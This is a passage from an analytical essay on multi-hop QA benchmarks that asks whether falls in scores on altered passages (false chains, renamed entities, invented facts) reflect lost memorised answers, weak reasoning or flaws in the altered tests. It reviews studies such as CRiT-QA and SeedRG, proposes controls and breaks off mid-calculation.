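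A strong system of the time scored 42.3 EM on the original questions and 26.7 with the added passages. The wrong answers are more informative than the fall itself. When the system got a question wrong that it had previously answered correctly, its new answer included text from an added passage 96.3% of the time. That share is somewhat inflated because some answers ran across several passages, but a shortcut would produce this pattern. Jiang and Bansal read 50 altered examples and found none in which an added passage contradicted the original answer.

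Training on similar passages raised the system's score from 26.7 to 37.7. An experiment by Min and colleagues shows that a model can recover in this way without learning to follow the chain. They chose new distractors that their single-paragraph model rated especially likely to contain the answer, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining it on distractors of the same kind raised its F1 to 60.1. The model still read one paragraph at a time, so it could not have learned to connect two. Some of the original fall must have occurred because the distractors were of an unfamiliar kind.

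### Plausible false chains

Large language models turned out to ignore Jiang and Bansal's passages. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested three models, and none scored lower with the passages than without them. Llama-2-70B had an F1 of 53.9 without them and 54.6 with them. A passage that describes the Valencia Street Circuit as an Indian IT company may be too odd to mislead a capable model, and it has no link to the other passages.

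Bhuiya and colleagues therefore created false passages that lead from one to the next. They started from HotpotQA questions that people had already split into two sub-questions. A program changed one detail in each question, and GPT-4 wrote a passage to answer each altered sub-question. For example, one question asks how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The program changed "home" to "playoff". In the new passages, the team held its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, which seats 4,500. The false passages replaced existing distractors, so the model still received ten passages.

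| Model | F1, original | F1, false passages | Fall with two | Fall with four | Fall, connected | Fall, unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 11.1 | 14.7 | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 12.1 | 21.4 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 17.7 | 25.3 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 20.6 | 35.4 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4 (250 questions) | – | – | 7.2 | 14.1 | – | – |

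GPT-3.5's score fell the most. With four false passages, its F1 fell from 78.5 to 43.1, a relative loss of 45%. GPT-4's fell from 91.1 to 77.0, a relative loss of 15%.

The last two columns test whether the models were following a complete wrong chain. In the unconnected version, one false passage might put the playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena while another gives the capacity of a different arena. If the harm came mainly from following the complete chain, breaking it should remove most of that harm. It removed more than half for Llama-2-13B, but Llama-2-70B and Mixtral lost about four fifths as much to unconnected passages as to connected ones, and GPT-3.5 lost slightly more. A model that has found the right arena should not use the capacity of one that no passage links to the team. Much of the loss therefore looks like the 2019 shortcut of matching only the last part of the question.

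The false passages might also be hard for people. Bhuiya and colleagues had five participants answer 49 of the altered questions and concluded that people have no difficulty with them, but their evidence is weak. The participants saw only the relevant lines and chose from four or five options, yet on average they got 70.6% right. Some of the errors came from a rule that counted an answer as wrong if the participant had reported a contradiction in the text. The study had no group that answered the same questions without the false lines, so we can't tell how much those lines lowered the scores.

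Bhuiya and colleagues also found signs of weak reasoning on unaltered text. They gave Llama-2-13B 1,000 HotpotQA questions along with their sub-questions. For 25% of the questions, it answered both sub-questions correctly and the full question incorrectly. The text contained no invented facts or misleading passages that could explain this. For another 10.7%, it answered the full question correctly despite getting a sub-question wrong. Wu and colleagues likewise found that only 36.3% of GPT-4's reasoning chains were fully correct.

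### How CRiT-QA adds new facts and false chains

Yun and colleagues presented CRiT-QA at the language-resources conference LREC in May 2026. It combines invented facts with false chains and, unlike CofCA, keeps the original questions from MuSiQue.

The process has four steps, and a language model carries out each of them. It first turns MuSiQue's sub-questions and their answers into a chain of subject, relation and object. It then replaces every object in the chain with an invented one, but keeps the relations and any names that come from the question. Where the answer to one hop is the subject of the next, the invented name carries over. Next, it rewrites the supporting passages around the new chain. Finally, it creates one false chain for each hop and writes a short passage for every new fact. The false chain swaps in objects of the same type, such as one person for another, and changes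 the relations. Applied to the *UHF* question, with invented names for illustration, the result might look like this:

| Passage | Role |
|---|---|
| Brightmoor Films distributed *UHF* | Correct chain, first hop |
| Daniel Harlow founded Brightmoor Films | Correct chain, second hop |
| Calder Records released the soundtrack of *UHF* | False chain that leaves at the first hop |
| Ruth Pell managed Calder Records | Continuation of that false chain |
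| Tessa Vane financed Brightmoor Films | False chain that leaves at the second hop |

The question is still "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?", and the correct answer is now Daniel Harlow.

Yun and colleagues tested two models at each stage of the alteration, and also with no passages at all.

| EM (F1) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts ("oracle") | 59.08 (73.99) | 34.96 (47.36) |
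| Invented facts | 50.86 (62.02) | 24.77 (31.18) |
| Invented facts and false chains | 47.74 (57.33) | 19.30 (25.20) |
| No passages | 0.00 (1.74) | 0.00 (1.27) |

The zeros in the last row confirm that no model can recall the new answers, but memory could still affect the other rows, since a model can recall the old answer and give that instead.

Most of the fall comes before any false chain is added. Gemini loses 8.2 of its 11.3 points when the facts change, and Qwen loses 10.2 of its 15.7. Yun and colleagues attribute this first loss to the difficulty of overriding memorised facts. The question still names *UHF*, so a model that has memorised facts about the film may have a real answer that conflicts with the invented one. If it answers "Mike Medavoy", it may have followed the chain correctly and then rejected the result, or it may not have used the passages at all. Memorised facts also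 no longer help models as they did on the original questions. Neither effect is a failure to link facts across steps. Jiang and Bansal traced wrong answers back to the added passages, but Yun and colleagues do not report their models' wrong answers, so we can't separate these cases.

The false chains are better evidence of weak reasoning. With them, Gemini's score falls another 3.1 points and Qwen's another 5.5. Stored answers cannot account for this further loss because the facts are already invented by that stage. The question and the correct answer also stay the same.

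### Problems with the baseline and the totals

It is unclear which passages the baseline used. Yun and colleagues define "oracle" as the question with only its supporting passages, but all four scores in the oracle row match those they report for MuSiQue itself, which supplies 20 passages. Two different settings are very unlikely to produce four identical scores.

This matters because CRiT-QA includes only the rewritten supporting passages and the false ones, without MuSiQue's ordinary distractors. If the baseline used all 20 passages, moving to invented facts also removed 16 to 18 distractors. That should have made the questions easier, so the 8.2-point fall would understate how much the invented facts lowered scores. If the baseline used only the supporting passages, the 8.2 points are a fairer measure of that effect, but the published MuSiQue scores then come from an easier task than the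 standard one, and comparing CRiT-QA scores with them exaggerates the fall.

Gemini's final score also differs between tables, at 47.74 in the test of each stage and 44.27 in the main results. The lower figure fits MuSiQue's full development set, because Gemini's scores for two, three and four hops average 44.27 when weighted by the number of questions of each length. Yun and colleagues do not explain the higher figure. With the lower figure, the false chains lower Gemini's score by 6.6 points instead of 3.1, and the total fall is 14.8 points instead of 11.3. The two final scores differ by 3.47 points, which is more than the smaller estimate of the false chains' effect. Qwen's score is the same in both tables.

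The falls look even larger when CRiT-QA is compared with other benchmarks. Gemini scores 44.27 on CRiT-QA, 22 points below its HotpotQA score and 29 below its 2WikiMultihopQA score. Yun and colleagues write that they do not intend a "strict head-to-head evaluation across datasets", because the benchmarks differ in structure. Of the three, only MuSiQue is a reasonable baseline, since CRiT-QA reuses MuSiQue's questions.

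Errors in the false chains could also have lowered the scores. Bhuiya and colleagues read all 132 examples in which they had changed an ordinary word instead of a name, and discarded 13 because of contradictions. Yun and colleagues built CRiT-QA with a fully automated process and don't describe a similar review. If some of CRiT-QA's false chains support a second defensible answer, models would lose points for giving it.

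### Longer questions

If models are weak at multi-step reasoning, they should do worse on questions that require more steps. Yun and colleagues found that all ten of their models scored lowest on four-hop questions.

| EM | MuSiQue | CRiT-QA | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.08 | 44.27 | 44.89 | 45.13 | 40.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.86 | 40.25 | 43.52 | 39.74 | 31.11 |
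| GPT-4o | 47.66 | 39.59 | 43.84 | 36.71 | 31.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.56 | 38.30 | 40.56 | 38.29 | 31.36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.68 | 30.93 | 34.80 | 30.13 | 20.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.37 | 30.02 | 32.16 | 29.87 | 23.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.96 | 19.30 | 22.80 | 16.97 | 12.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.51 | 18.55 | 22.08 | 15.13 | 14.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.74 | 16.94 | 20.88 | 15.53 | 7.41 |
| LongChat 13B | 18.54 | 11.14 | 13.84 | 10.13 | 5.93 |

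The number of hops is not the only thing that changes across these columns, because each hop brings its own false chain. Suppose that a false chain shares the correct hops up to the point where it leaves, and then needs a new passage for every remaining hop. An unbranched question with *N* hops then has

$$N + (N-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

false passages. That is 3 for two hops, 6 for three and 10 for four. A four-hop question therefore has twice as many correct passages as a two-hop one, but more than three times as many false ones. Yun and colleagues designed the difficulty to grow in this way. To separate the two effects, they would have had to give questions of different lengths the same number of false passages.

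MuSiQue questions with more hops are also harder when the evidence is unaltered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 12.4 points between two and four hops on CRiT-QA, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, run as a ReAct agent, dropped 12.6 points in Liu's tests on the original passages. The models and set-ups differ, but the similarity suggests that much of the decline was already present in MuSiQue. Yun and colleagues don't report scores by hop for the unaltered questions, which would show how much.

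The decline is also too shallow for failed hops to explain most of the errors. If Gemini 2.5 Pro got each hop right with the same probability *p*, and every error came from a failed hop, its two-hop score would imply *p*² = 0.449, or *p* = 0.67. It should then score about 20% on four-hop questions, but it scores 40.7%. Its scores fit much better if it gets about 95% of hops right and loses roughly half of all answers for reasons that do not depend on length. Those reasons could include strict matching against a single reference answer and a preference for real-world facts. This is a crude estimate, since hops are neither equally hard nor independent, but all ten models do better on four-hop questions than the first calculation predicts.

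### What the view can still claim

Part of the case for this view does not depend on why the scores fell. A system that reasons from the text it receives should be able to work with unfamiliar facts. If a passage names Daniel Harlow as the founder, and the instructions are to use only the passages, the system should answer "Daniel Harlow" regardless of what it learned about Orion in training. It should also reject Ruth Pell, because releasing a soundtrack is different from distributing a film. Provided the altered questions are sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of this standard. Its score dropped by between a fifth and a quarter, depending on which of its two totals is right.

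It is harder to show that the missing skill is multi-step reasoning. To reject a false chain, a model has to notice a small difference, such as "playoff" instead of "home", and a careless reader could miss that in a single-hop question too. Evaluators could check by asking each sub-question separately with the false passages still present. A model that answered the sub-questions correctly but failed the full question would have trouble combining the steps, while one that also failed the sub-questions would be reading carelessly. Bhuiya and colleagues asked sub-questions only with the ordinary passages, and Yun and colleagues reported no sub-question scores.

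The view also fits older models better than current ones. Tao and colleagues tested three 2026 models on a set of HotpotQA questions that included Bhuiya and colleagues' false chains, and the models averaged 87.8%.

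## The view that the fall comes from changes in the test

Scores can fall because the model memorised answers or is weak at multi-step reasoning, but they can also fall because the altered questions are worse. A program that rewrites passages may drop a needed fact, reverse a comparison or introduce names unlike any in the model's training data.

A small share of unanswerable questions can lower a score noticeably. If an alteration makes a share *b* of the questions unanswerable and the model's accuracy on the rest stays at *a*, its score falls by *ab*. GPT-4 lost 7.9 of its 71.4 points on CofCA's altered HotpotQA passages, so making 11% of the questions unanswerable would have been enough to cause the whole fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.2 points when CRiT-QA's facts changed, and 14% would have been enough to cause that fall.

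### SeedRG's altered questions

*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* reports a much larger fall that is hard to explain by memory alone. Its method, SeedRG, uses GPT-4o-mini to extract a graph of each question's reasoning and another of its passages, with entities as nodes and relations as edges. The model invents a replacement of the same type for every entity, such as one composer for another, and SeedRG puts the new name in the question, passages and answer. SeedRG then extracts the graphs again and discards any example whose structure has changed. Finally, a model answers the new question three times without passages. If any response contains the right answer, SeedRG tries other names.

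The paper concludes that this preserves difficulty, because the graphs' size and density stay within 5% of the originals. But accuracy with the supporting passages fell for every model on every benchmark. The main results split this accuracy into accuracy without the passages and the gain from adding them. The figures below are the sums of the two, and they match those in the appendix.

| Accuracy with supporting passages, original → altered | HotpotQA (74 questions) | 2WikiMultihopQA (70) | QASC (100) |
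|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8 → 43.2 | 82.9 → 57.1 | 93.0 → 85.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2 → 73.0 | 92.9 → 78.6 | 99.0 → 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.1 → 51.4 | 81.4 → 57.1 | 98.0 → 92.0 |

QASC is a set of multiple-choice science questions. The middle column is probably 2WikiMultihopQA, although the paper cites the older WikiHop. The example question, about the nationality of a band's lead singer, is in natural language and chains two relations, like 2WikiMultihopQA's compositional questions. WikiHop's questions are not in natural language.

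The samples are small, but a fall of 20 to 41 points on HotpotQA is too large to put down to chance. It is also too large for the loss of memorized answers to be a likely explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 23 of the 74 original HotpotQA questions correctly without any passages. With the supporting passages it got 60 right, and after the renaming it got 38. If the loss of memorized answers caused the whole fall of 22, then for 22 of the 23 questions Gemini could answer without passages, it must have been unable to find the answer in the text. Yet it found the answer to at least 37 of the other 51. Memory of intermediate facts may have helped with some of those 51, so memory could have contributed more in total than the no-passage score suggests.

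SeedRG also did not add any false chains. The models received only the supporting passages, and each question kept the same reasoning steps. The remaining possibility is that the renaming made the questions harder or made some of them invalid.

### Machine-written style

Rewriting with a language model can produce stiff sentences, unusual word choices or an even tone that hides which detail matters. These flaws probably explain little of the fall in SeedRG, because its standard passages keep the original sentences and change only the names. In a separate test, SeedRG rebuilt the passages from the facts in the graph, so a language model wrote every sentence, and accuracy stayed close to the standard version for all three models. Accuracy fell when SeedRG kept the same entities but changed the relations between them in the graph.

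Changes in wording do lower scores, as CofCA's paraphrase stage showed. Edits by people have a similar effect. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced HotpotQA's supporting paragraphs with revised versions from Wikipedia's edit history, and kept only questions whose reference answer still appeared in the text. Thirteen models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters lost an average of 4.7% of their original score, and at most 5.9%. The average loss is about three points for a model that started at 70.

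In these edits, Wikipedia's editors reworded text, but they also updated facts, and a few vandalised the page. An edit can remove a fact needed to reach the answer while leaving the answer in the paragraph. On SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark of questions about single passages, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro found that where an edit fell mattered more than its type. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of cases where every model stayed right, but in only 34.5% of cases where at least one model newly failed.

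### Unfamiliar names

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. A model may therefore split an invented name into fragments that rarely appeared together in its training data. An invented name also lacks the clues that a familiar one gives, such as whether it belongs to a person or a town.

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, tried to separate this effect from the loss of stored knowledge. They took questions whose answer was a person, an organisation or a place, and renamed that entity wherever it appeared. A BERT model trained on HotpotQA scored 60.0 EM on the original questions. It scored 56.8 with names borrowed from other answers in the test set, which cut the link to what the model had stored about the real entity but were of a kind found in its training data. It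 scored 54.9 with names from public databases and 49.5 with random strings such as "Uqlcs". On this reading, lost knowledge accounts for 3.2 points of the fall with random strings, and the strangeness of the strings accounts for the other 7.3.

Names from the databases lowered BERT's score most when the answer was a place, by 11.9 points, compared with 2.3 when it was a person. Yan and colleagues suggest that BERT's training data contained too few different place names for it to handle new ones. They also found that larger models were no more robust. By contrast, Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, tested African names on SQuAD and found that larger models were more robust and that names of people were especially hard.

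Both experiments used small models. Current models are trained on far more names, so the effect is probably smaller today, though neither experiment can show by how much. SeedRG's replacement names, such as Raimonds Bērziņš for a singer and Mellow Vibes Harmony for a band, are also fairly ordinary and much less strange than "Uqlcs".

### Moved evidence

When evaluators add, remove or regenerate passages, the supporting passages may end up in different positions. To measure the effect of position alone, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, gave five models 18 documents for each of 1,246 two-hop MuSiQue questions and moved the two supporting documents without changing any text.

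Ministral-8B scored 29.7 EM when both supporting documents were among the first six, and 14.75 points less when both were among the last six. The average gap between the best and worst thirds of the text was smaller, at 8.3 points. Moving a document within its third changed scores by only 1.9 points on average. The effect could be larger on 2WikiMultihopQA, where Qwen2.5-14B's score on inference questions fell from 30.0 when the evidence came first to 10.3 when it came last.

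Placing just one supporting document in the middle was enough to cause most of the drop in Ministral's score. The model scored 21.5 with one document at the beginning and one in the middle, and 18.7 with both in the middle third.

Zhang and colleagues then told the models which two documents contained the answer. When the evidence was in the last third, scores rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points. In many of the questions they had been getting wrong, the models could evidently combine the facts but had failed to pick out the right documents. However, the instruction also reduced the search from 18 documents to two, which may have made the facts easier to combine. The smallest gain was for Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

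An average loss of 8.3 points is as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss when CRiT-QA's facts changed. Still, none of the tested models had more than 32 billion parameters, and frontier models may be much less sensitive to order. Position cannot explain the fall on SeedRG, because the models received no distractors that could make the evidence harder to find. Other evaluators can rule out an effect of position by putting each altered passage exactly where the original was.

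### Questions that no longer fit their passages

Even the original benchmarks leave some facts unstated. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether retrieved passages contained the fact needed for each hop in MuSiQue. When those passages included the benchmark's own supporting passage, the model judged the sub-question answerable in only 81.7% of 3,275 cases. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the model's judgment differed from people's in 16 of 200 checked cases, and in 12 of those 16 the model had rejected evidence that people accepted.

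Readers and models can often fill such gaps when the names are real. Suppose a question asks for the country where a singer was born, and the passage gives only the city, Glasgow. Most readers and most models know that Glasgow is in Scotland. If an evaluator renames the city Tarnholm and the country Velland, nothing connects the two, and the question can't be answered. The model can no longer use what it knows about Glasgow, but it could have answered the original question without having memorised the answer. SeedRG's structure check would not catch this problem, because the link is missing from the graph both before and after the change.

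But broken questions cannot explain all of SeedRG's fall. By the formula *ab*, the alteration would have had to break 48% of the HotpotQA questions to account for GPT-5's result, 37% for Gemini's and 22% for Claude's. All three models answered the same altered questions, so the share of broken questions must be the same for each. Claude got 54 of the 74 right, which leaves 20 that could be unanswerable. It also got ten right without any passages, so a few broken questions may have counted as correct. Even if all ten were broken, the total would be 30 of 74, or 41%, which is less than the 48% needed to account for GPT-5's result.

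Allowing for memorised answers narrows the differences but doesn't remove them. With the earlier estimates of how often each model would find an answer in the text, the required shares become 36%, 29% and 17%. The remaining differences could arise if many of the altered questions are only partly supported, and Claude gave the most likely answer to these while GPT-5 declined to answer. Without passages, Claude answered ten questions correctly and GPT-5 answered one, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The paper doesn't report that people checked whether the altered questions have answers, though 74 questions are few enough for someone to read them all.

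Checks of simpler alterations found some broken questions, but not enough to explain a fall of this size. Yan and colleagues examined questions from a trivia benchmark in which names had been replaced, 30 for each type of entity. The substitution was valid in 86.7% of the questions about people and 96.7% of those about organisations or places. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro had people read 210 of the SQuAD 2.0 cases that at least one model failed only after the alteration, and the readers could still find a correct answer in 86% of them. The remaining 14% is a share of the failures, so the share of all edited questions that were broken may be quite different.

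### Wrong reference answers and missing aliases

A question can be answerable and still have the wrong answer in the key. If a question asks which of two directors was born first, and a program replaces their names and birth years, the birth order may reverse while the key still lists the same director under the new name. A model that reads the new dates correctly is then marked wrong.

Faulty answer keys are also common in the original benchmarks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from 15 popular benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In the reading-comprehension benchmarks, which included HotpotQA, they found problems with up to 30% of examples. Most of these were questions with too many acceptable answers to list. Such flaws also lower the score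 on the original benchmark, so they cause a fall only if the alteration adds new ones. A partial exception is a model that learned the faulty answers because the benchmark was in its training data, since it would lose that advantage when the answers change.

Missing aliases are a more likely source of new errors. A benchmark may already list accepted variants of the names of real people and companies, but someone has to write the variants for an invented name. Zhang and colleagues estimate that looser scoring would raise their MuSiQue results by roughly 8 to 15 points.

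Aliases don't seem to be the main problem in CRiT-QA. If models had been giving shortened forms of the new names, they would have earned partial credit under F1, and F1 would have fallen less than EM. Instead, when the facts changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12.0 points of F1 and 8.2 of EM, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 16.2 and 10.2. For SeedRG, the best hint is QASC, where models choose from listed options. Scores there fell by 6 to 13 points, much less than on HotpotQA. That could reflect easier scoring, but multiple choice also makes it easier to guess when the evidence is incomplete.

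### Whether sensitivity to wording is a failure of reasoning

A defender of the weak-reasoning view can reply that a good reasoner should find the same answer whether a founder is called Mike Medavoy or Owen Strand, and whether the passage about him comes second or seventeenth. Yan and colleagues take this position on names, and expect a robust model to withstand any renaming. The reply is strong when the change leaves the question answerable and the answer key correct. A model that loses 15 points because someone reordered its documents has a real defect, since users will encounter documents in every order. But even a perfect reasoner would lose points when the question is unanswerable or the answer key is wrong, so the reply doesn't apply to those losses.

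If the questions are sound, a fall in scores reveals a lack of either capability or reliability. Vendrow and colleagues define a model's capability as the hardest tasks it can do, and its reliability as the tasks it can do consistently without error. On the *UHF* question, a model that cannot combine the two facts will fail however an evaluator words or orders the passages, apart from lucky guesses. An unreliable model will get some versions right and others wrong. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested were often unreliable, since pointing to the right documents recovered many of the lost answers.

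An evaluator can measure a model's reliability separately from its ability by writing several equivalent versions of each question's passages, for example ten. The share of questions that the model answers correctly in all ten versions measures its reliability. The share it answers correctly in at least one is a generous estimate of its ability, because it includes correct guesses. With only one altered version of each question, the evaluator cannot distinguish reliability from ability.

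Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, controlled for the effect of unfamiliar text in another way. They generated 4,200 football reports with questions such as "Who scored the farthest goal?" In one report, Naomi Daniel curls in a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins scores from 23. In the altered version, Daniel "almost" curls it in, so the correct answer becomes Collins. A control version leaves out the sentence about Daniel, so the answer is also Collins, but answering correctly doesn't require understanding "almost".

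If *B*, *I* and *C* are the sets of questions that a model gets right in the original, altered and control versions, its score is

$$\frac{|B \cap I \cap C|}{|B \cap C|}$$

The score counts only questions for which a model answers both the original and the control correctly, so it excludes failures caused by an inability to handle football reports. The systems of the time still averaged only 19%, while people answered 87% of the altered questions correctly. When a model got the original and the control right but the altered version wrong, it gave the original answer 82% of the time. It had apparently ignored the word "almost", which is a failure of comprehension rather than a reaction to strange text. BERT scored 98% after training on similar examples, so such models could learn the skill.

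The same approach would work for false chains. An evaluator could add them only to questions that the model answers correctly both before and after renaming. Any further drop in score could not then come from unfamiliar names or from questions that the renaming had broken. However, the set of questions would be smaller and easier, because it would exclude any that the model had failed for any reason.

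### Measuring the effect of the test

The most direct control for style is to run the original passages through the same rewriting program, with instructions to keep every name and fact, and ask the same questions. This probably understates the effect of rewriting on altered passages, because a model can answer questions about the original facts from memory even when the rewrite is bad. For example, a model that remembers who founded Orion can answer the *UHF* question even if the new version of passage B is garbled. A better control compares two wordings of the same invented facts, as CofCA's paraphrase stage and SeedRG's rebuilt passages do.

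An evaluator can check whether unfamiliar names cause the fall by comparing scores on invented names with scores on names borrowed from other questions, as Yan and colleagues did. If scores fall only with the invented names, the cause is their unfamiliarity.

Human readers are needed to find broken questions and faulty answer keys. They should answer a random sample of the altered questions, mixed with originals, using only the passages and without knowing which questions were altered. Checking only the questions a model got wrong cannot show what share of all the altered questions are broken. If people score 95% on the originals and 85% on the altered versions, a ten-point drop in a model's score is not evidence that it reasons worse than people do.

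## Why the size of a fall cannot choose between the three views

Suppose a model scores 85% on a benchmark's original questions and 70% on the altered ones. Lost memories, weak reasoning and a changed test can each produce these scores, and so can a mixture of them.

### One fall, three causes

If the cause is memory, the model might work out 70% of the answers from the passages both before and after the alteration. On the original questions it also recalls half of the answers that it can't work out, so its score is

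$$0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.85$$

The alteration makes the recalled answers useless and the score drops to 70%.

If weak reasoning causes the fall, the model recalls no answers from memory. It gets 85% of the original answers from the passages, some through shortcuts. When the evidence is altered, false chains or missing cues mislead it on 15 of every 100 questions, although every altered question is sound.

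If the test causes the fall, the model recalls nothing and reasons as well as before. It still answers 85% of the valid questions, but the alteration has left a share *b* of the questions with no answer in the text or with a wrong answer key. Solving 0.85 × (1 − *b*) = 0.70 gives *b* = 0.176, so about 18% of the altered questions are invalid. This assumes that the model gets none of the invalid questions right and that the valid ones are no easier than average.

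Like the earlier estimate for GPT-5, the memory calculation assumes that whether the model can answer a question from memory is independent of whether it can answer it from the text. Without that assumption, out of every 100 questions, the model only has to answer from memory 15 that it can't answer from the text. It may also be able to answer from memory all, some or none of the 70 that it can answer from the text. Its no-context accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 85% with the same 15-point fall.

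To allow for mixtures, let *r* be the share of original questions that the model can answer from the passages, and *k* its chance of recalling an answer that it can't find there. Let *r*′ be the share of sound altered questions that it answers correctly. Then

$$\text{fall} = \big[\,r + (1-r)\,k\,\big] - (1-b)\,r'$$

An evaluator who knows only the two scores has two equations and four unknowns, so different sets of values can produce the same scores. For example, *r* = 0.80, *k* = 0.25, *r*′ = 0.75 and *b* = 0.067 also give 85% and 70%, with each cause contributing five points to the fall.

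Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *SynthWorlds* that a model may fail questions that concern only invented entities because the chain of reasoning is too hard, or because the model lacks the background knowledge it normally uses. Tao and colleagues warn that "noise can make a benchmark harder without making it more diagnostic".

### A dispute over arithmetic problems

Researchers have already had the same argument over school mathematics problems. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote 50 new versions of each of 100 word problems from the benchmark GSM8K, changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning.

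ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* offers another explanation, which is that small models make more mistakes with longer numbers. One template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an example allows only totals between 100 and 500, while the original problem involves 62 toys. From Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on simple additions, the post estimates that the model would complete the template's three operations correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the numbers were closer to the original ones. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark. For Llama-3-8B the estimated difference is only 0.8 points, so the explanation does not work equally well for every model.

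Larger numbers in one template could be an exception, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the numbers were larger across the whole altered set. The models could therefore have chosen the right operations and still lost points on the arithmetic. Memorised answers could also have contributed to the fall, since GSM8K was public long before the test.

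### What else each view predicts

Evaluators can separate the three causes by measuring other things, because the views differ in what those measurements should show.

| Measurement | Lost memorised answers | Weak multi-step reasoning | Changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score still fall when only names and numbers change, in matched pairs? | Yes | Little or not at all, if the steps and cues stay the same | Only if the new names are hard to read or the renaming breaks questions |
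| Do look-up questions suffer as much as reasoning questions? | Yes, relative to their error rates | No, mainly reasoning questions suffer | Yes, if the faults affect both types |
| Do wrong answers repeat real-world facts? | Often, if the question keeps its real names | Seldom; they come from false chains or other passages | Seldom; many are defensible answers or refusals |
| Do correct answers on the original questions survive the deletion of evidence? | Often, whichever passage goes | Often, if the shortcut doesn't need the deleted passage | Seldom |
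| Does a rewrite that keeps every fact also lower the score? | No | Little, unless it removes a shortcut | Yes, if the wording is at fault |

Each column describes a case in which that cause acts alone.

Renaming stops the model from answering from memory but leaves the number of steps unchanged. In the 85% example, careful renaming would therefore cause the whole 15-point fall if the cause is memory, and no fall if the cause is added false chains. People must check the renamed questions, because broken ones could also cause a fall. Tighidet et al. and Gu et al. both built paired tests of this kind.

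A look-up question asks for something the passage states directly. Comparing the falls in points would be misleading here, because a model rarely needs its memory when the answer is easy to find. Suppose it finds 95% of look-up answers and again recalls half of the rest. Without that recall, its score falls only 2.5 points, from 97.5% to 95%. Yet its error rate doubles, as it does on the harder questions, where errors rise from 15% to 30%. On the weak-reasoning view, the error rate on look-up questions should barely change.

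The prediction about wrong answers depends on which names remain. After a counterfactual edit, a model that can't find the new founder in the *UHF* question may answer "Mike Medavoy". In the example, the model recalls the real answer to 15 of the 30 questions it gets wrong, so half of its errors could repeat real facts. Full renaming removes the names that would prompt this recall. Finding few real-world answers after full renaming is therefore weaker evidence against the memory view than finding few after a counterfactual edit.

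Deleting a supporting passage tests the original score rather than the fall. If the model knows half of all the answers, it can still give 50 of its 85 correct answers without the passage, or 59%. If it knows only the 15 that it can't find in the text, it can still give 15 of the 85, or 18%. A model that relies on a shortcut should be affected more by some deletions than by others. In the *UHF* question, it might not need the passage that names Orion as the distributor, but it would need the one that names the founder. Tao and colleagues delete passages one at a time, which can reveal such differences.

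The rewriting test, like the paraphrase stage of CofCA, can show whether a change in wording lowers scores. It can't show whether a reversed comparison or a missing fact lowers them, because a faithful rewrite introduces neither. The altered questions may therefore still have these faults even if scores don't fall after rewriting.

Real falls may have several causes, and the measurements can then estimate how much each contributes. In the mixture where each cause accounts for five points, a checked renaming should lower the score from 85% to 80%. Adding sound false chains should lower it to 75%, and human readers should find about 7% of the questions in the full altered set invalid.

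### Comparing each question with its own altered version

These tests must reliably measure differences that are often only a few points. A paired comparison, which compares each original question with its own altered version, makes the measurement more precise. It also avoids the problem with CofCA's main comparison, which used different questions on the two sides.

Suppose a model answers 300 questions in both versions, with these results:

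| | Right when altered | Wrong when altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 204 | 36 | 240 |
| Wrong on the original | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 216 | 84 | 300 |

The score falls 8 points, from 80% to 72%. A different set of 300 questions would give a slightly different figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and gives formulas for the standard error, the typical size of such chance variation. The paper uses them to compare two models, but they work equally well for one model on two versions of a question.

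For the paired calculation, count 1 for each of the 36 questions that the model got right only in the original, −1 for each of the 12 that it got right only in the altered version, and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.08, and the standard error is

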